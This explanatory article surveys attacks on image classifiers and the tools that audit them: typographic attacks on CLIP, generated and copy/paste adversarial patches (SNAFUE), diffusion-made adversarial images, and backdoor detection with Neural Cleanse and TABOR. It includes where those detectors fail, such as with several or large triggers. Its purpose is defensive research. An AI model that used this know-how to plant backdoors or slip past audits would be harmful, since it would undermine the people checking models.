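Hufe and colleagues tested a version of CLIP that other researchers had adapted to diagnose skin lesions. Written words lowered its accuracy at detecting melanoma by up to 22 per cent and could make it classify a malignant lesion as benign.

### Switching off the heads that read

The newer models are vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. The model makes its embedding of the image from an extra token, the class token. Each attention head assigns weights to the patches and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the class token. If only a few heads carry information about written words to the class token, switching off those heads might stop the words from misleading the model without harming the rest of it.

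Hufe and colleagues first looked for where in the network CLIP recognises written words. They trained linear probes on the class token at every layer, some to predict the object and others to predict the written word. Information about the object built up gradually, while information about the word appeared abruptly in the second half of the network. By the last layer, the probes could identify the word more than 99 per cent of the time.

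To find the heads responsible, they added words to the bottom edge of 10,000 photographs and measured how much of each head's attention to the patches fell on that strip. They then switched off heads one at a time, from the highest share to the lowest. A head stayed off only if this improved accuracy on attacked images, and the procedure stopped when accuracy on ordinary images had fallen by one percentage point. The final list contained at most 10.1 per cent of the heads. Moving these heads' attention away from the patches weakened the attack and moving it towards them strengthened it, so the heads contribute to the attack's effect.

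This repair, called Dyslexify, raised accuracy on attacked ImageNet photographs by 17 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy on ordinary images usually fell by less than one point, although one model lost 1.74 points on a set of aircraft photographs. For the melanoma model, accuracy under attack rose by up to 19.3 per cent, and accuracy on ordinary images improved in three of four datasets.

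Hufe and colleagues point out that the repair protects only the class token. Vision-language models such as LLaVA also use the patch tokens, where the words are still present. They didn't test attacks designed to get round the repair, reasoning that typographic attacks are non-differentiable, so an attacker can't use gradients to improve them. An attacker can still try many words, fonts and positions, though. A model that ignores writing also can't read signs or documents, so the repair suits only applications that don't require reading.

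### Sparse features instead of single units

CLIP's units, like InceptionV1's, often respond to several unrelated things, and *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* uses this to attack the model. Its method describes each unit by a set of texts and finds concepts that share a unit by accident, such as ships and cars. It then generates images that need no written words to mislead CLIP, because they are full of objects that the model associates with the wrong class.

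The features of a sparse autoencoder may help separate these meanings. In *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on the layers of a small CLIP model. The images that most strongly activated a single unit were often a mixture, while some features responded clearly to one thing, such as blonde hair or written text.

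They also set units and features to high values and watched how CLIP's answers changed over a vocabulary of about 5,000 concepts. A sample of a quarter of the units in one late layer gave them control over about 50 concepts, while a quarter of the features gave them control over about 550. Much of that difference arises because the dictionary has far more features than the layer has units. The share that could be steered was similar, at roughly 10 to 15 per cent of each.

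Joseph and colleagues reduced CLIP's vulnerability to typographic attacks by suppressing features that respond to text, and they claim to have outperformed all earlier defences. Liu and colleagues consider the result comparable to that of Defense-Prefix but left it out of their own comparison because the code wasn't available. *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023) adds a learned token before each class name and leaves the model unchanged.

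Liu and colleagues combined the two approaches. They trained a separate sparse dictionary for each attention head in the last fifth of the network and used the features to decide which heads respond to text. One of their measures, the clarity score, needs no labels or added words. It in effect automates the inspection of dataset examples, by taking the images that most strongly activate a feature and averaging the similarity of their CLIP embeddings over all pairs. Images that activate a feature for Siamese cats resemble one another, so the score is high. A feature for text might respond to a camera lens, a book cover and a watermarked landscape, which have little else in common, so its score is low.

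Their other measure, text attribution, does require added words. The program writes a word along one edge of each image, then calculates the average contribution to the feature per patch, both for the patches with text and for the rest. If the averages are 0.09 with text and 0.01 elsewhere, the score is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.01) = 0.9. After choosing heads by either measure, the researchers moved all of those heads' attention from the patches to the class token.

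The table gives the average percentage of objects that the five models classified correctly in the comparison by Liu and colleagues. RTA-100 contains 1,000 real and synthetic attacks, and the sticky-note set has 171 photographs. The last column covers ImageNet photographs with text added by an image-editing program.

| Repair | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Sticky notes | Added text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
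| None | 81.5 | 55.1 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4 | 63.6 | 67.8 | 70.1 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 66.1 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Heads chosen by clarity score | 80.5 | 69.9 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Heads chosen by text attribution | 81.1 | 70.8 | 75.8 | 76.7 |

If the edited photographs would have been about as easy to classify as the ordinary ones without their text, the attack lowered the models' accuracy by 23.8 points, and the best repair recovered 19 of them. Accuracy doesn't quite measure the attack's success rate, because a repaired model may reject the written word and still choose a third, wrong class. Hufe and colleagues show the written word's influence in a picture of a firearm with the word "banana". Changing the heads' attention lowered the probability of "banana" from 96.8 to 24.6 per cent.

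When Liu and colleagues chose heads by the clarity score, the largest model lost about three points of accuracy on ordinary images, more than the average across models. They reduced this loss to 0.4 points by suppressing a head only when its output was unusually strong compared with its output on images without text. This weakened the defence somewhat, lowering average accuracy on the sticky-note images from 82.4 to 76.8 per cent.

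The sparse features may not have been necessary. Liu and colleagues also ranked the heads with a simple gradient measure that uses no dictionary, then compared each ranking with the benefit of switching off each head on its own. On the smaller of two models, the rank correlation was 0.65 for the simple measure, 0.57 for text attribution and 0.71 for the clarity score. On the larger model, it was 0.40 for both the simple measure and the clarity score. A dictionary therefore gives little help in choosing heads to someone who already suspects that writing is the problem and can add words to images. The dictionary's advantage is that the clarity score works without any added text.

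Even the clarity score depends on the images the auditor supplies. When Liu and colleagues overlaid words from a set of five on the test images, the score's correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.17 on the smaller model and from 0.28 to zero on the larger one. The score compares images by their CLIP embeddings, which are similar for pictures with the same word on them, so the features for text looked as coherent as the features for cats. The ranking recovered when they compared the same images with DINOv2, an image model trained without any text.

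## Synthetic features turned into photographs that fool a ResNet-50

Unlike the words that mislead CLIP, an ordinary adversarial patch is usually hard to describe even after someone has found it. A program that adjusts pixels directly can find a patch that makes a classifier mistake a bee for a fly, but a person sees only a dense pattern with no recognisable object. The auditor then knows that this patch fools the network but can't predict what else would.

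Such patches are still useful for measuring how fragile a network is. *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location* (2025) pasted ten of them into all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, in three sizes and at closely spaced positions, and found stable hot spots. These results show an auditor where in a picture a network is vulnerable, but not which feature of the patch is responsible.

People can misinterpret a patch even when it looks like a recognisable object. If it seems to show coloured balls, the network may be fooled by the balls or by a fine texture that nobody notices. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, call such unnoticed patterns "hidden motifs". They make patches with an image generator to make them easier for people to describe, then check the description by pasting a photograph of the described object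 into a scene.

### Patches drawn by a generator

Casper and colleagues use a generator called BigGAN. They keep its weights fixed and adjust the activations inside one of its layers, along with small changes to its input. If δ stands for these adjustments, the program looks for

δ* = arg min over δ of { average over x, t, l of [ −log p(A) + R(A) ] }

Here A is the photograph x with the patch at position l, after a random transformation t. The transformations include changes of colour, blur, rotation and perspective. The attacked network gives the target class, which is the wrong answer, a probability p(A), so −log p(A) falls towards zero as p(A) approaches 1.

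A patch for "fly" that simply showed a fly would teach the auditor nothing. The researchers therefore add optional terms to the penalty R that disguise the patch as something else:

R = λ₁·TV + λ₂·F + λ₃·H + λ₄·log q

TV is the total variation penalty. F is low when BigGAN's discriminator, a network trained to tell generated pictures from photographs, classifies the patch as a photograph. A second classifier supplies the other two terms. H is low when this classifier puts most of its probability on any one class, and q is its probability for the target class. Together, H and q favour a patch that looks like one specific thing other than the target.

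A disguised patch can still resemble its target class. One patch that makes the network classify a scene as a pufferfish looks like a crane to people, and the network also classifies the patch as a crane when given it alone. But the crane's colouring and pattern are somewhat like a pufferfish's, and these may dominate once the patch is shrunk to fit into a scene.

### Tests on a ResNet-50

Casper and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network trained on ImageNet, with patches covering one sixteenth of the image. They compared seven versions of the attack. For each version, they collected 250 patches that the network didn't classify as the target class on their own, then measured the average probability of the target class over 100 patched photographs. The version that adjusted pixels directly was the least effective. Real photographs of the target class, shrunk to patch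 size, produced an average target-class probability of only 0.24 per cent, so a successful patch does more than add a small picture of the target.

The researchers also made 100 patches with every disguise term, printed the ten that worked best digitally and photographed each beside nine objects, including a banana and a toaster. The network recognised all nine objects without a patch. With a patch, it gave the target class an average probability of 31 per cent, more than half of what the same patches achieved digitally. The standard deviation was about as large as the average, so the effect varied greatly between photographs.

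An auditor without access to the weights would find it harder to make patches that work. Many of the patches the team made against a group of other networks failed on the ResNet-50, although a sizeable share still gave the target class an average probability above 10 per cent.

### Copy/paste attacks designed by hand

The researchers saw coloured circles in the patches that made the network classify bees as flies, and the circles reminded them of traffic lights. They pasted a photograph of a traffic light into a picture that the network had classified as a bee with 55 per cent confidence. The network then classified the picture as a fly with 97 per cent confidence. Other patches suggested that adding something blue would make the network classify an Indian elephant as an African one, and it did when they pasted in a blue object.

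Ordinary feature visualisation would probably have missed both. When Casper and colleagues made class images for the same pairs, they found little sign of traffic lights in the images for "fly", and the images for the African elephant were no bluer than those for the Indian elephant. Class images for similar classes tend to look alike, but the patch search starts from photographs of bees, which already contain wings and legs, so it can find the extra feature that shifts the classification towards "fly".

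The team acknowledges that these attacks are a proof of concept. For three of its four examples, it tried at most ten photographs of objects, and it shows results only for the six of 50 source images on which the pasted object had the largest effect. The fourth was an attempt to make the ResNet-50 classify traffic lights as flies, which *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* later counted as unsuccessful.

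### SNAFUE

In those experiments, someone still had to look at the patches, guess an object and find a picture of it. SNAFUE (Search for Natural Adversarial Features Using Embeddings) does this automatically. *Diagnostics for Deep Neural Networks with Automated Copy/Paste Attacks* introduced the method in 2022, and Casper and colleagues describe it again in an appendix to their 2023 paper on red teaming. Both accounts describe attacks on a ResNet-18, a smaller relative of the ResNet-50. The 2023 paper also applies SNAFUE to a ResNet-50 with planted backdoors.

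Suppose the auditor wants to know what makes the network mistake a photocopier for a printer. SNAFUE then works as follows:

1. The program makes 30 synthetic patches with BigGAN and keeps the ten that are best at producing the answer "printer". People no longer have to recognise these patches, and the program drops the penalties that made them look realistic.
2. It runs each patch through the ResNet-18 and records the activations in the last layer before the logits as the patch's embedding.
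3. It computes the same kind of embedding for a library of 265,457 natural images of objects, scenes and surfaces. It needs to do this only once for each network.
4. It selects the 300 natural images whose embeddings have the highest cosine similarity to any of the ten patches. It skips any image for which "printer" is among the network's ten most probable answers.
5. It pastes each of the 300 at random positions into 50 photographs of photocopiers, and keeps the ten that raise the probability of "printer" most.

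For this pair, the method found pictures of cats.

For each pair of classes, testing the whole library on 50 photographs would take about 13.3 million classifications, while testing 300 images takes 15,000. This shortcut works only if images with similar embeddings also have similar effects when pasted into a scene. The embeddings come from the network under attack, so an image of a cat and a synthetic smear can have similar embeddings even if people would see no resemblance.

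Before comparing embeddings, the program gives less weight to features that vary more across the ten patches, relative to their mean. For each feature, it divides the standard deviation across the patches by the mean and subtracts the result from 1, with a minimum of zero. A feature with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 gets a weight of 0.75, while one with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.5 gets a weight of zero. The program also multiplies each patch's whole embedding by a score for how well the patch worked. As described, this second weighting should only remove patches with a score of zero, because cosine similarity ignores a vector's length.

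### How many attacks it found

The success rate of a pasted image is the share of source photographs that the network assigns to the target class after the image is added, minus the share it already assigned to that class. The main experiment paired each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with the five classes the network most confuses it with. A second experiment used ten kinds of clothing as sources and ten traffic-related objects, such as a street sign and a fire engine, as targets. The researchers chose these classes because a vehicle's vision system that confused them might fail to detect a pedestrian.

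| | Similar classes | Clothing and traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of classes | 5,000 | 100 |
| Natural images kept | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Images that succeeded at least half the time | 3,451 (6.9%) | 1 (0.1%) |
| Pairs with an image that worked on at least one photograph | 4,999 | 87 |

The best image succeeded at least half the time for 963 of the 5,000 pairs of similar classes, or about 19 per cent. The program chose the images by their effect on ImageNet's 50 validation photographs of the source class, so the reported rates are probably somewhat higher than an auditor would see on new photographs.

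As a control, the researchers cut patches from the centres of real photographs of the target class and screened them in the same proportion. Of these, 10.4 per cent succeeded at least half the time. SNAFUE's images did about two thirds as well, even though the program had rejected any that the network associated with the target. The control doesn't show how 300 random library images would have done after the same screening, so it is unclear how much the search for neighbours contributes.

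In the clothing experiment, the synthetic patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, but their natural neighbours rarely did. Whatever made the synthetic patches effective was mostly missing from those neighbours, perhaps because it was a hidden motif or an object that the library didn't contain. An auditor who has a powerful synthetic patch therefore can't assume that some ordinary object will have the same effect.

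### Recovering earlier discoveries

The researchers knew of nine successful copy/paste attacks on ImageNet classifiers. Three came from the activation atlas, three from patches made with BigGAN, and three from work by Hernandez and colleagues, who described a network's units in words. SNAFUE found effective natural images for all nine pairs of classes without human help. In most cases the images showed features similar to those people had found, and SNAFUE also found some new ones.

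At least six of these attacks had first targeted other networks, an InceptionV1 and a ResNet-50. Their success on a ResNet-18 suggests that many of these weaknesses come from the shared training data or from properties common to convolutional networks. But the researchers chose which pairs of classes SNAFUE would try, and in the three cases from Hernandez and colleagues it had to fool the network on only one photograph. The test shows that SNAFUE can find the misleading object once someone has named the two classes, which is easier than finding the weakness without knowing the classes.

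The search of similar classes covered only half a per cent of the possible pairings of a source class with a target class. Those pairings are a reasonable place to look for natural weaknesses, which tend to lie between classes that resemble each other. But an attacker who plants a backdoor can link any two classes, so an audit that relied on the same search could easily miss the pair the attacker chose.

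### What a working photograph establishes

When pasting in a photograph changes the ResNet-50's classification of most source images, the experiment has demonstrated a weakness, whether or not anyone understands the synthetic patch. A hidden motif in the photograph could still be causing the change, but that is less likely when ten different photographs work and all show a cat.

"Cats make envelopes look like cartons" is still an interpretation. Casper and colleagues attribute this error to bias in the training data. Black and white birds also make the network misclassify images as killer whales, which they attribute to internal features that don't distinguish the two animals. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment doesn't show which applies, or that the whole cat is needed. An auditor could test this by pasting in new cats, cats without their backgrounds, and other animals with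 similar fur.

Sometimes there is no obvious interpretation to test. In the attack that makes the network classify a redbone as a vizsla (both are reddish-brown dogs), several of the images contain brown animals, noses, blue backgrounds or green grass, and looking at them doesn't show which of these matters. The images for "damselfly" and "dragonfly" have little in common. In another case, SNAFUE unsurprisingly made the network classify hippopotamuses as Indian elephants by pasting in African elephants.

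The researchers also tried to automate the naming by using one program to caption each image and ChatGPT to summarise the captions. The summaries correctly identified cats and children. For the black and white birds, the summary mentioned birds but not their colouring, and for a set of images with parallel lines, ChatGPT found no common theme. People did clearly better, but this ChatGPT was from the GPT-3.5 generation, and current models might do much better.

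SNAFUE can also miss faults. It can't find an object that isn't in the library, and it may overlook one that is. When the researchers added the triggers of four planted patch backdoors to the library, only two of the four were among the ten images it selected for their respective attacks. Making more synthetic patches is unlikely to help much, since the results were similar with anything from 4 to 64. This is probably because the patches were so alike, which means a second weakness between the same two classes could go unnoticed.

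### Diffusion models as the source of images

Casper and colleagues expected their patches to improve with better generators. More recent work often uses diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. Some of this work is meant only to build attacks. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) lists several methods that attack object detectors by using diffusion to make patches or alter whole images.

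In *NatADiff*, Collins, French and colleagues (2025) make complete pictures instead of patches. They guide Stable Diffusion with a prompt that names both the true class and a wrong one, and with gradients from the classifier that push the image towards the wrong class. They average these gradients over random transformations of the image, which weakens invisible noise and makes visible features of the wrong class more common. When they used a ResNet-50 for guidance and chose a wrong class similar to the true one, that network misclassified 99.3 per cent of the pictures, and eight other networks misclassified between 45 and 72 per cent.

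Such high transfer rates suggest that the networks rely on the same misleading features. However, the success rate counts every answer other than the intended class as an error. If a picture of a burger contains part of a banana, the answer "banana" may be fair, so a person would have to check the pictures before calling these answers faults.

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the purpose of SNAFUE. It searches for words to use in an image prompt. The language model BERT fills the gaps in the prompt, Stable Diffusion generates a picture from the completed prompt, and the classifier scores the picture. The gradient runs back through all three networks to adjust a set of numbers that influences which words BERT chooses. A second language model then reads captions of 50 successful pictures and writes a report on what the classifier seems to rely on.

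For 15 ImageNet classes known to depend on incidental features, an average of 63% of the pictures activated the intended class, compared with 43% when the prompt contained only the class name. The results varied widely between classes. The researchers also added the most prominent visual cue from each report to the prompt, and the classifier's activation rose. This tests the explanation by experiment, much as pasting in a photograph does, but Stable Diffusion generates a new picture and may add other things along with the cue.

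Carnemolla and colleagues also trained a classifier to judge age from faces, using data in which age group and sex were linked. People rated the reports on this classifier at least 4 out of 5 on average. But the raters already knew about the bias, so their scores don't show whether a report would have revealed it to someone who didn't know. The search takes about ten minutes per class, or roughly a week for all of ImageNet. It can find only what a short phrase can describe and Stable Diffusion can generate.

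In *Explaining in Diffusion* (2024), a vision-language model proposes named features, a diffusion model edits them into images, and the method ranks them by how much they change the classifier's logits. Because the features have names, nobody has to guess what a strange picture depicts, but the method can rank only the features that the vision-language model proposed.

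## Rebuilding a hidden trigger: Neural Cleanse and TABOR

SNAFUE looks for images that push one class towards another. A typical planted trigger sends photographs of every other class to the same target class, so an auditor can look for one small change that works on all of them. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a test that needs only the network and a set of clean, correctly labelled images.

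### Class visualisation in part of a photograph

Neural Cleanse starts from real photographs instead of noise and replaces only part of each, with the same pattern in the same place every time. A mask m gives each pixel a value between 0 and 1, and a pattern p gives each pixel a colour. The altered photograph is

x′ = x(1 − m) + pm

Where m is 1, the pattern covers the photograph completely, and where m is 0, the photograph stays as it was. For each class t, the program then looks for

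min over m and p of { average over x of ℓ(t, f(x′)) + λ|m| }

Here f is the network and ℓ is the loss, which falls towards zero as the network's probability for class t approaches 1. The sum of the mask's values, |m|, is roughly the number of pixels replaced. The program adjusts λ during the search so that more than 99 per cent of the clean images still end up in class t.

This method is class visualisation with different restrictions. It penalises the area of the pattern instead of penalising unnatural images, and it averages over many photographs instead of applying random movements. Both changes make a planted trigger easier to find. In the goose example, the search got stuck on plumage because its starting image contained more plumage than trigger. Photographs of cars and teapots contain hardly any plumage, and turning them into a convincing goose means changing many pixels, whereas adding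 a planted white square might mean changing only 16.

### Finding a class that is too easy to reach

If class t has a backdoor trigger, the smallest change that moves every image into t can be no larger than that trigger. Wang and colleagues expect classes without a backdoor to need a much larger change, so they run the search for each class and look for a mask that is unusually small compared with the others.

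To decide what counts as unusual, they use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The program finds the median mask size, then the distance of each size from that median. The median of those distances is the MAD. The score of a class is

score = |size − median| / (1.4826 × MAD)

The factor 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the mask sizes follow a normal distribution. A class is suspect if its score is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

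Suppose ten classes have mask sizes of 98, 102, 95, 110, 100, 105, 97, 103, 99 and 20. The median is 99.5 and the MAD is 3.0, which becomes 4.45 after scaling. The last class is 79.5 below the median, so it scores about 17.9 and the program flags it. The class with a mask size of 110 scores 2.4 but passes, because its mask is larger than the median.

The test can go wrong if these numbers change slightly. If the backdoored class had needed a mask of 92 instead of 20, it would have scored 1.7 and gone undetected. If the network had been clean but its last class had happened to need a mask of 90, that class would have scored 2.1, a false alarm. The test also fails if half the classes have backdoors. With five masks of 20 and five of around 100, the small masks are no longer outliers and score less than 1.

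The threshold of 2 looks easy to exceed by chance in a network with many classes. If mask sizes were independent and normally distributed, each clean class would have about a 2.3 per cent chance of being flagged, and a clean network with 43 classes would raise a false alarm about 63 per cent of the time. The clean networks that Wang and colleagues tested all stayed under the threshold, so their mask sizes evidently didn't fit these assumptions, but other clean networks may not stay under it.

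The search took 14.6 seconds per class for a face recogniser with 1,283 classes, or 5.2 hours in total on one graphics processor. The researchers cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing only those for the 100 most suspicious classes and 100 others chosen at random. They estimate that the full search could take up to 17 days for their most complicated networks.

### Recovered triggers beside the originals

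Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored networks. They made four by poisoning the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner, covering about 1 per cent of the image. One of these networks recognised handwritten digits, one recognised traffic signs and two recognised faces. The other two networks were face recognisers backdoored with an earlier method called Trojan Attack. In this method, the attacker uses a form of feature visualisation to find a pattern that strongly activates chosen units, then retrains the network to associate that pattern with the target class.

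All six backdoored networks scored above 3, and their clean counterparts scored below 2. However, the test flagged 23 clean classes as well as the real target in the face recogniser with 1,283 classes, and one clean class in a network with a Trojan Attack backdoor. The researchers don't consider these errors serious, because the flagged classes are easier to reach than others and repairing them does little harm.

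The table compares the original triggers with the recovered ones. Sizes are sums of mask values, so they are roughly numbers of pixels.

| Network and trigger | Original size | Recovered size | Recovered position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, white square | 16 | 12.0 | same place |
| Traffic signs, white square | 16 | 14.7 | same place |
| Faces (1,283 people), white square | 25 | 22.8 | same place |
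| Faces (65 people), white square | 576 | 171.1 | same place |
| Faces, Trojan Attack square | 3,481 | 311.2 | elsewhere |
| Faces, Trojan Attack watermark | 3,598 | 574.2 | elsewhere |

A viewer could reasonably guess from the first three recovered patterns that the attacker had used a small block in the corner. The colours were less reliable, as many recovered pixels in colour images weren't white. Wang and colleagues suggest that a network may not learn a trigger's exact shape and colour, and that the penalty on area removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need.

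The two recovered Trojan Attack patterns worked like the original triggers but didn't look like them. They were about a tenth and a sixth of the original size and appeared in a different part of the image. Even so, every recovered pattern in the study changed the classifier's answer to the target class on more than 97.5 per cent of images. An auditor would learn which class the attacker had chosen, but would probably find nothing by searching the training data for anything that looked like the recovered pattern.

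The recovered pattern and the original trigger also differ in their effects inside the network. The researchers measured the average activation of the 1 per cent of units in the second-to-last layer that were most relevant to the backdoor. In the traffic-sign network, it was 43 on clean images, 270 with the recovered pattern and 304 with the original trigger. In the network with the Trojan Attack square, the figures were 2.1, 8.1 and 17.1, so the recovered pattern activated these units only about half as strongly as the original trigger.

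This affected one of the repairs. When the team switched off the 30 per cent of units in that layer that responded most to the recovered pattern, the pattern's success rate fell to 10.1 per cent, but the attacker's own square still worked on 87.3 per cent of images. An auditor who checked the repair with the recovered pattern would have thought the network was almost safe.

Retraining was more effective. The team added the recovered pattern to some clean images, kept their correct labels and trained the network on them for one pass. This reduced the original square's success rate to 3.7 per cent, but retraining on clean images alone reduced it to 10.9 per cent, so the recovered pattern contributed little. In the traffic-sign network, the pattern accounted for nearly all the improvement, since the trigger still worked on 95.7 per cent of images after clean retraining but on only 0.14 per cent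 after retraining with the pattern.

### False triggers on traffic signs

The search produces a mask for every class, whether or not the class has a backdoor. In *TABOR*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019) ran the search on one clean and one backdoored traffic-sign classifier. Some of the resulting patterns were specks scattered over the image, and others were very large. A few were compact and looked like something an attacker might have planted, but they covered the sign. Even when the search found the planted trigger, the recovered pattern could spread well beyond it.

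The false patterns still made the classifiers mislabel some images. Guo and colleagues regard them as natural backdoors, which arise without an attacker.

TABOR adds four penalties to the search, one for each kind of unwanted pattern:

- For large patterns, it penalises R₁ = λ₁E(m) + λ₂E(p(1 − m)). E is the elastic net, which adds two measures of size, one based on absolute values and the other on squares. The second term discourages the program from leaving colour in the pattern outside the mask.
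- For scattered patterns, it penalises R₂ = λ₃s(m) + λ₄s(p(1 − m)), where s adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels. This resembles the total variation penalty in ordinary feature visualisation.
- For patterns that cover the sign, it penalises R₃ = λ₅ℓ(c, f(x(1 − m))), where c is the image's correct class. The program blacks out the masked area and checks whether the network still recognises the sign. If it doesn't, the mask has covered something essential.
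- For patterns that spread beyond the trigger, it penalises R₄ = λ₆ℓ(t, f(pm)). The program shows the network the pattern alone on a black background, which should be enough to produce the target class. The idea comes from attribution methods that look for the smallest set of pixels responsible for an answer.

TABOR also replaces mask size with a new score before applying the MAD test:

A = log(area) + log(roughness) − log(a₁) − log(a₂) − log(a₃)

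Area and roughness are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Here a₁ is the share of images that the pattern causes the network to misclassify, a₂ is the network's accuracy when the program removes the pattern from the altered images, and a₃ is its accuracy when the program keeps only the most important pixels of those images. A low score is suspicious.

Suppose two patterns differ only in a₂, the network's accuracy when the area the pattern covers is blacked out. Accuracy is 95 per cent for a pattern in a corner and 20 per cent for one on the sign. Their TABOR scores differ by log(0.95 / 0.20), or about 1.6, so the corner pattern looks more suspicious. Neural Cleanse would score them equally because they have the same area.

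Whether that is an improvement depends on where attackers put their triggers. Guo and colleagues considered only geometric shapes and common symbols in the corners, arguing that a trigger in the middle would also hide the object from people. But their paper opens with the example of a stop sign with a sticky note on it. In a closely cropped photograph of the sign, the note might well not be in a corner, and R₃ would penalise it if it covered enough of the lettering.

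The later conference version relies less on this assumption. Guo, Wang and colleagues, in *Towards Inspecting and Eliminating Trojan Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, keep the penalty on large patterns but drop those on scattered patterns and on patterns that cover the object. In place of the fourth penalty, they run a second search for the smallest part of the mask that still produces the target class. If m̂ is the trimmed mask and the image has d² pixels, the new score is

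A = log((|m| − |m̂|) / d²) − log(a₁)

A real trigger should lose few pixels when the program trims it. If one mask shrinks from 70 pixels to 60 and another from 200 to 60, the first loses 10 pixels and the second loses 140. If their success rates are equal, their scores differ by log 14, or about 2.6.

### How many backdoors each method found

For the conference version, Guo and colleagues trained one clean network and 20 backdoored networks on each of five datasets, varying the trigger's shape, size and position. The table's middle column of detection results combines the patterns from Neural Cleanse with TABOR's new score. A network counts as detected if the method identified the right target class, even if it also flagged a clean class.

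| Dataset | Neural Cleanse | Neural Cleanse with TABOR's score | TABOR | Mask overlap, Neural Cleanse | Mask overlap, TABOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 5 of 20 | 11 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.11 | 0.42 |
| Faces (LFW) | 16 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
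| Faces (YouTube Face) | 15 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

On traffic signs, Neural Cleanse missed 14 of the 20 backdoors and identified the wrong target class for another. It found the target in the other five networks, but also flagged clean classes in four of them. TABOR found all 20 targets, but also flagged clean classes in five networks.

Across the five datasets, the number of detections rose from 54 with Neural Cleanse to 82 with the new score and 100 with TABOR. More than half of the gain came from comparing the same patterns in a better way, and the rest came from better patterns. Auditors who only want to know whether a network has a backdoor can benefit from the new score without a clearer picture of the trigger.

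The results on clean networks are much weaker evidence. Neural Cleanse raised false alarms on the clean traffic-sign and ImageNet networks, while TABOR raised none. But the study tested only five clean networks, and a method that wrongly flags 30 per cent of clean networks would still have about a one in six chance of raising no false alarms on all five. The 2019 version of the study reported no false alarm from Neural Cleanse on its clean ImageNet network.

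The two teams also disagree about how well Neural Cleanse detects triggers on traffic signs. In its developers' tests, it detected white squares of up to 14 × 14 pixels in 32 × 32 images. *TABOR* (2019) reports that it missed squares of every size from 6 × 6 to 14 × 14 in the bottom right corner. Both teams used the same collection of signs and similar networks, and planted the backdoors by poisoning.

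Guo and colleagues found that changing the weight of the penalty made almost no difference, so the explanation may be how each team trained its networks or ran the search. Because they were promoting a competing method, their figure of 5 in 20 is probably better read as a sign that Neural Cleanse can be unreliable outside its developers' setup than as the method's normal detection rate.

### How much of the trigger appears in the picture

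The overlap figures in the table are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision is the share of the recovered mask that lies on the real trigger, and recall is the share of the real trigger that the mask covers. If a recovered mask has 40 pixels and 30 of them lie on a 64-pixel trigger, precision is 0.75, recall is 0.47 and F1 is 0.58. The score ignores colour, so a green square recovered in place of a white one would get a perfect score.

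TABOR did best on simple shapes. For an 8 × 8 white square in the bottom right corner of a traffic sign image, its 2019 version reached a precision of 0.95 and a recall of 0.98, while Neural Cleanse scored 0.58 on both. A person could easily recognise TABOR's result as a square.

The Firefox logo was harder to recover. Across ten traffic-sign networks with this trigger, TABOR's masks covered between 26 and 52 per cent of the logo. The network may need only part of the logo to recognise the trigger, in which case a penalty on the mask's area will favour that part. The auditor may then see only a fragment and be unable to identify the object. Casper and colleagues later tested TABOR and other tools with human readers.

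A method can also detect a backdoor correctly but produce a useless picture of the trigger. When Guo and colleagues planted a 20 × 20 logo in the bottom left corner of ImageNet photographs, TABOR's mask covered only about 1 per cent of it. They still counted this as a successful detection because TABOR had identified the right class. An auditor who hoped to find the logo in the training data would not learn of this failure from detection rates alone.

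Better patterns seemed to help with repair. After retraining with the patterns from Neural Cleanse, the original triggers still worked on an average of 75.5 per cent of traffic-sign images and 89.6 per cent of ImageNet images. With TABOR's patterns, the rates were 1.5 and 5.8 per cent. However, these averages don't isolate the effect of pattern quality, because Neural Cleanse had failed to identify many of the target classes.

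### Large triggers and several triggers at once

Both methods assume that the attacker has planted one small, fixed trigger that works on images of most classes. Wang and colleagues tested what happens when parts of this assumption fail. They found that a square of randomly coloured pixels was no harder to detect than a white one, so a complicated trigger can still be detected as long as it is small and stays in one place.

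Neural Cleanse had more trouble with larger triggers. It could detect triggers covering up to about 19 per cent of a traffic-sign image and 18 per cent of a digit, but as much as 39 per cent of an image in the face recogniser with 1,283 classes. Clean classes tend to need larger masks when a network has many classes, so the mask for a large trigger can still stand out as unusually small.

An attacker can also plant several backdoors. Once more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes had their own triggers, the outlier test could no longer identify the affected classes reliably. The search still recovered patterns that looked like the original triggers, and the masks for the affected classes were all smaller than those for the clean ones. A person inspecting the patterns might therefore notice backdoors that the outlier test misses.

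If several triggers lead to one class, the search tends to find the easiest one. Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions on traffic signs, all with the same target. One run found and repaired only one of them, but three rounds of detection and repair reduced the success rate of all nine to below 5 per cent. Guo and colleagues tested TABOR on two triggers for one class. After they repaired the first backdoor, TABOR found the second in the traffic-sign network but not in the ImageNet one.

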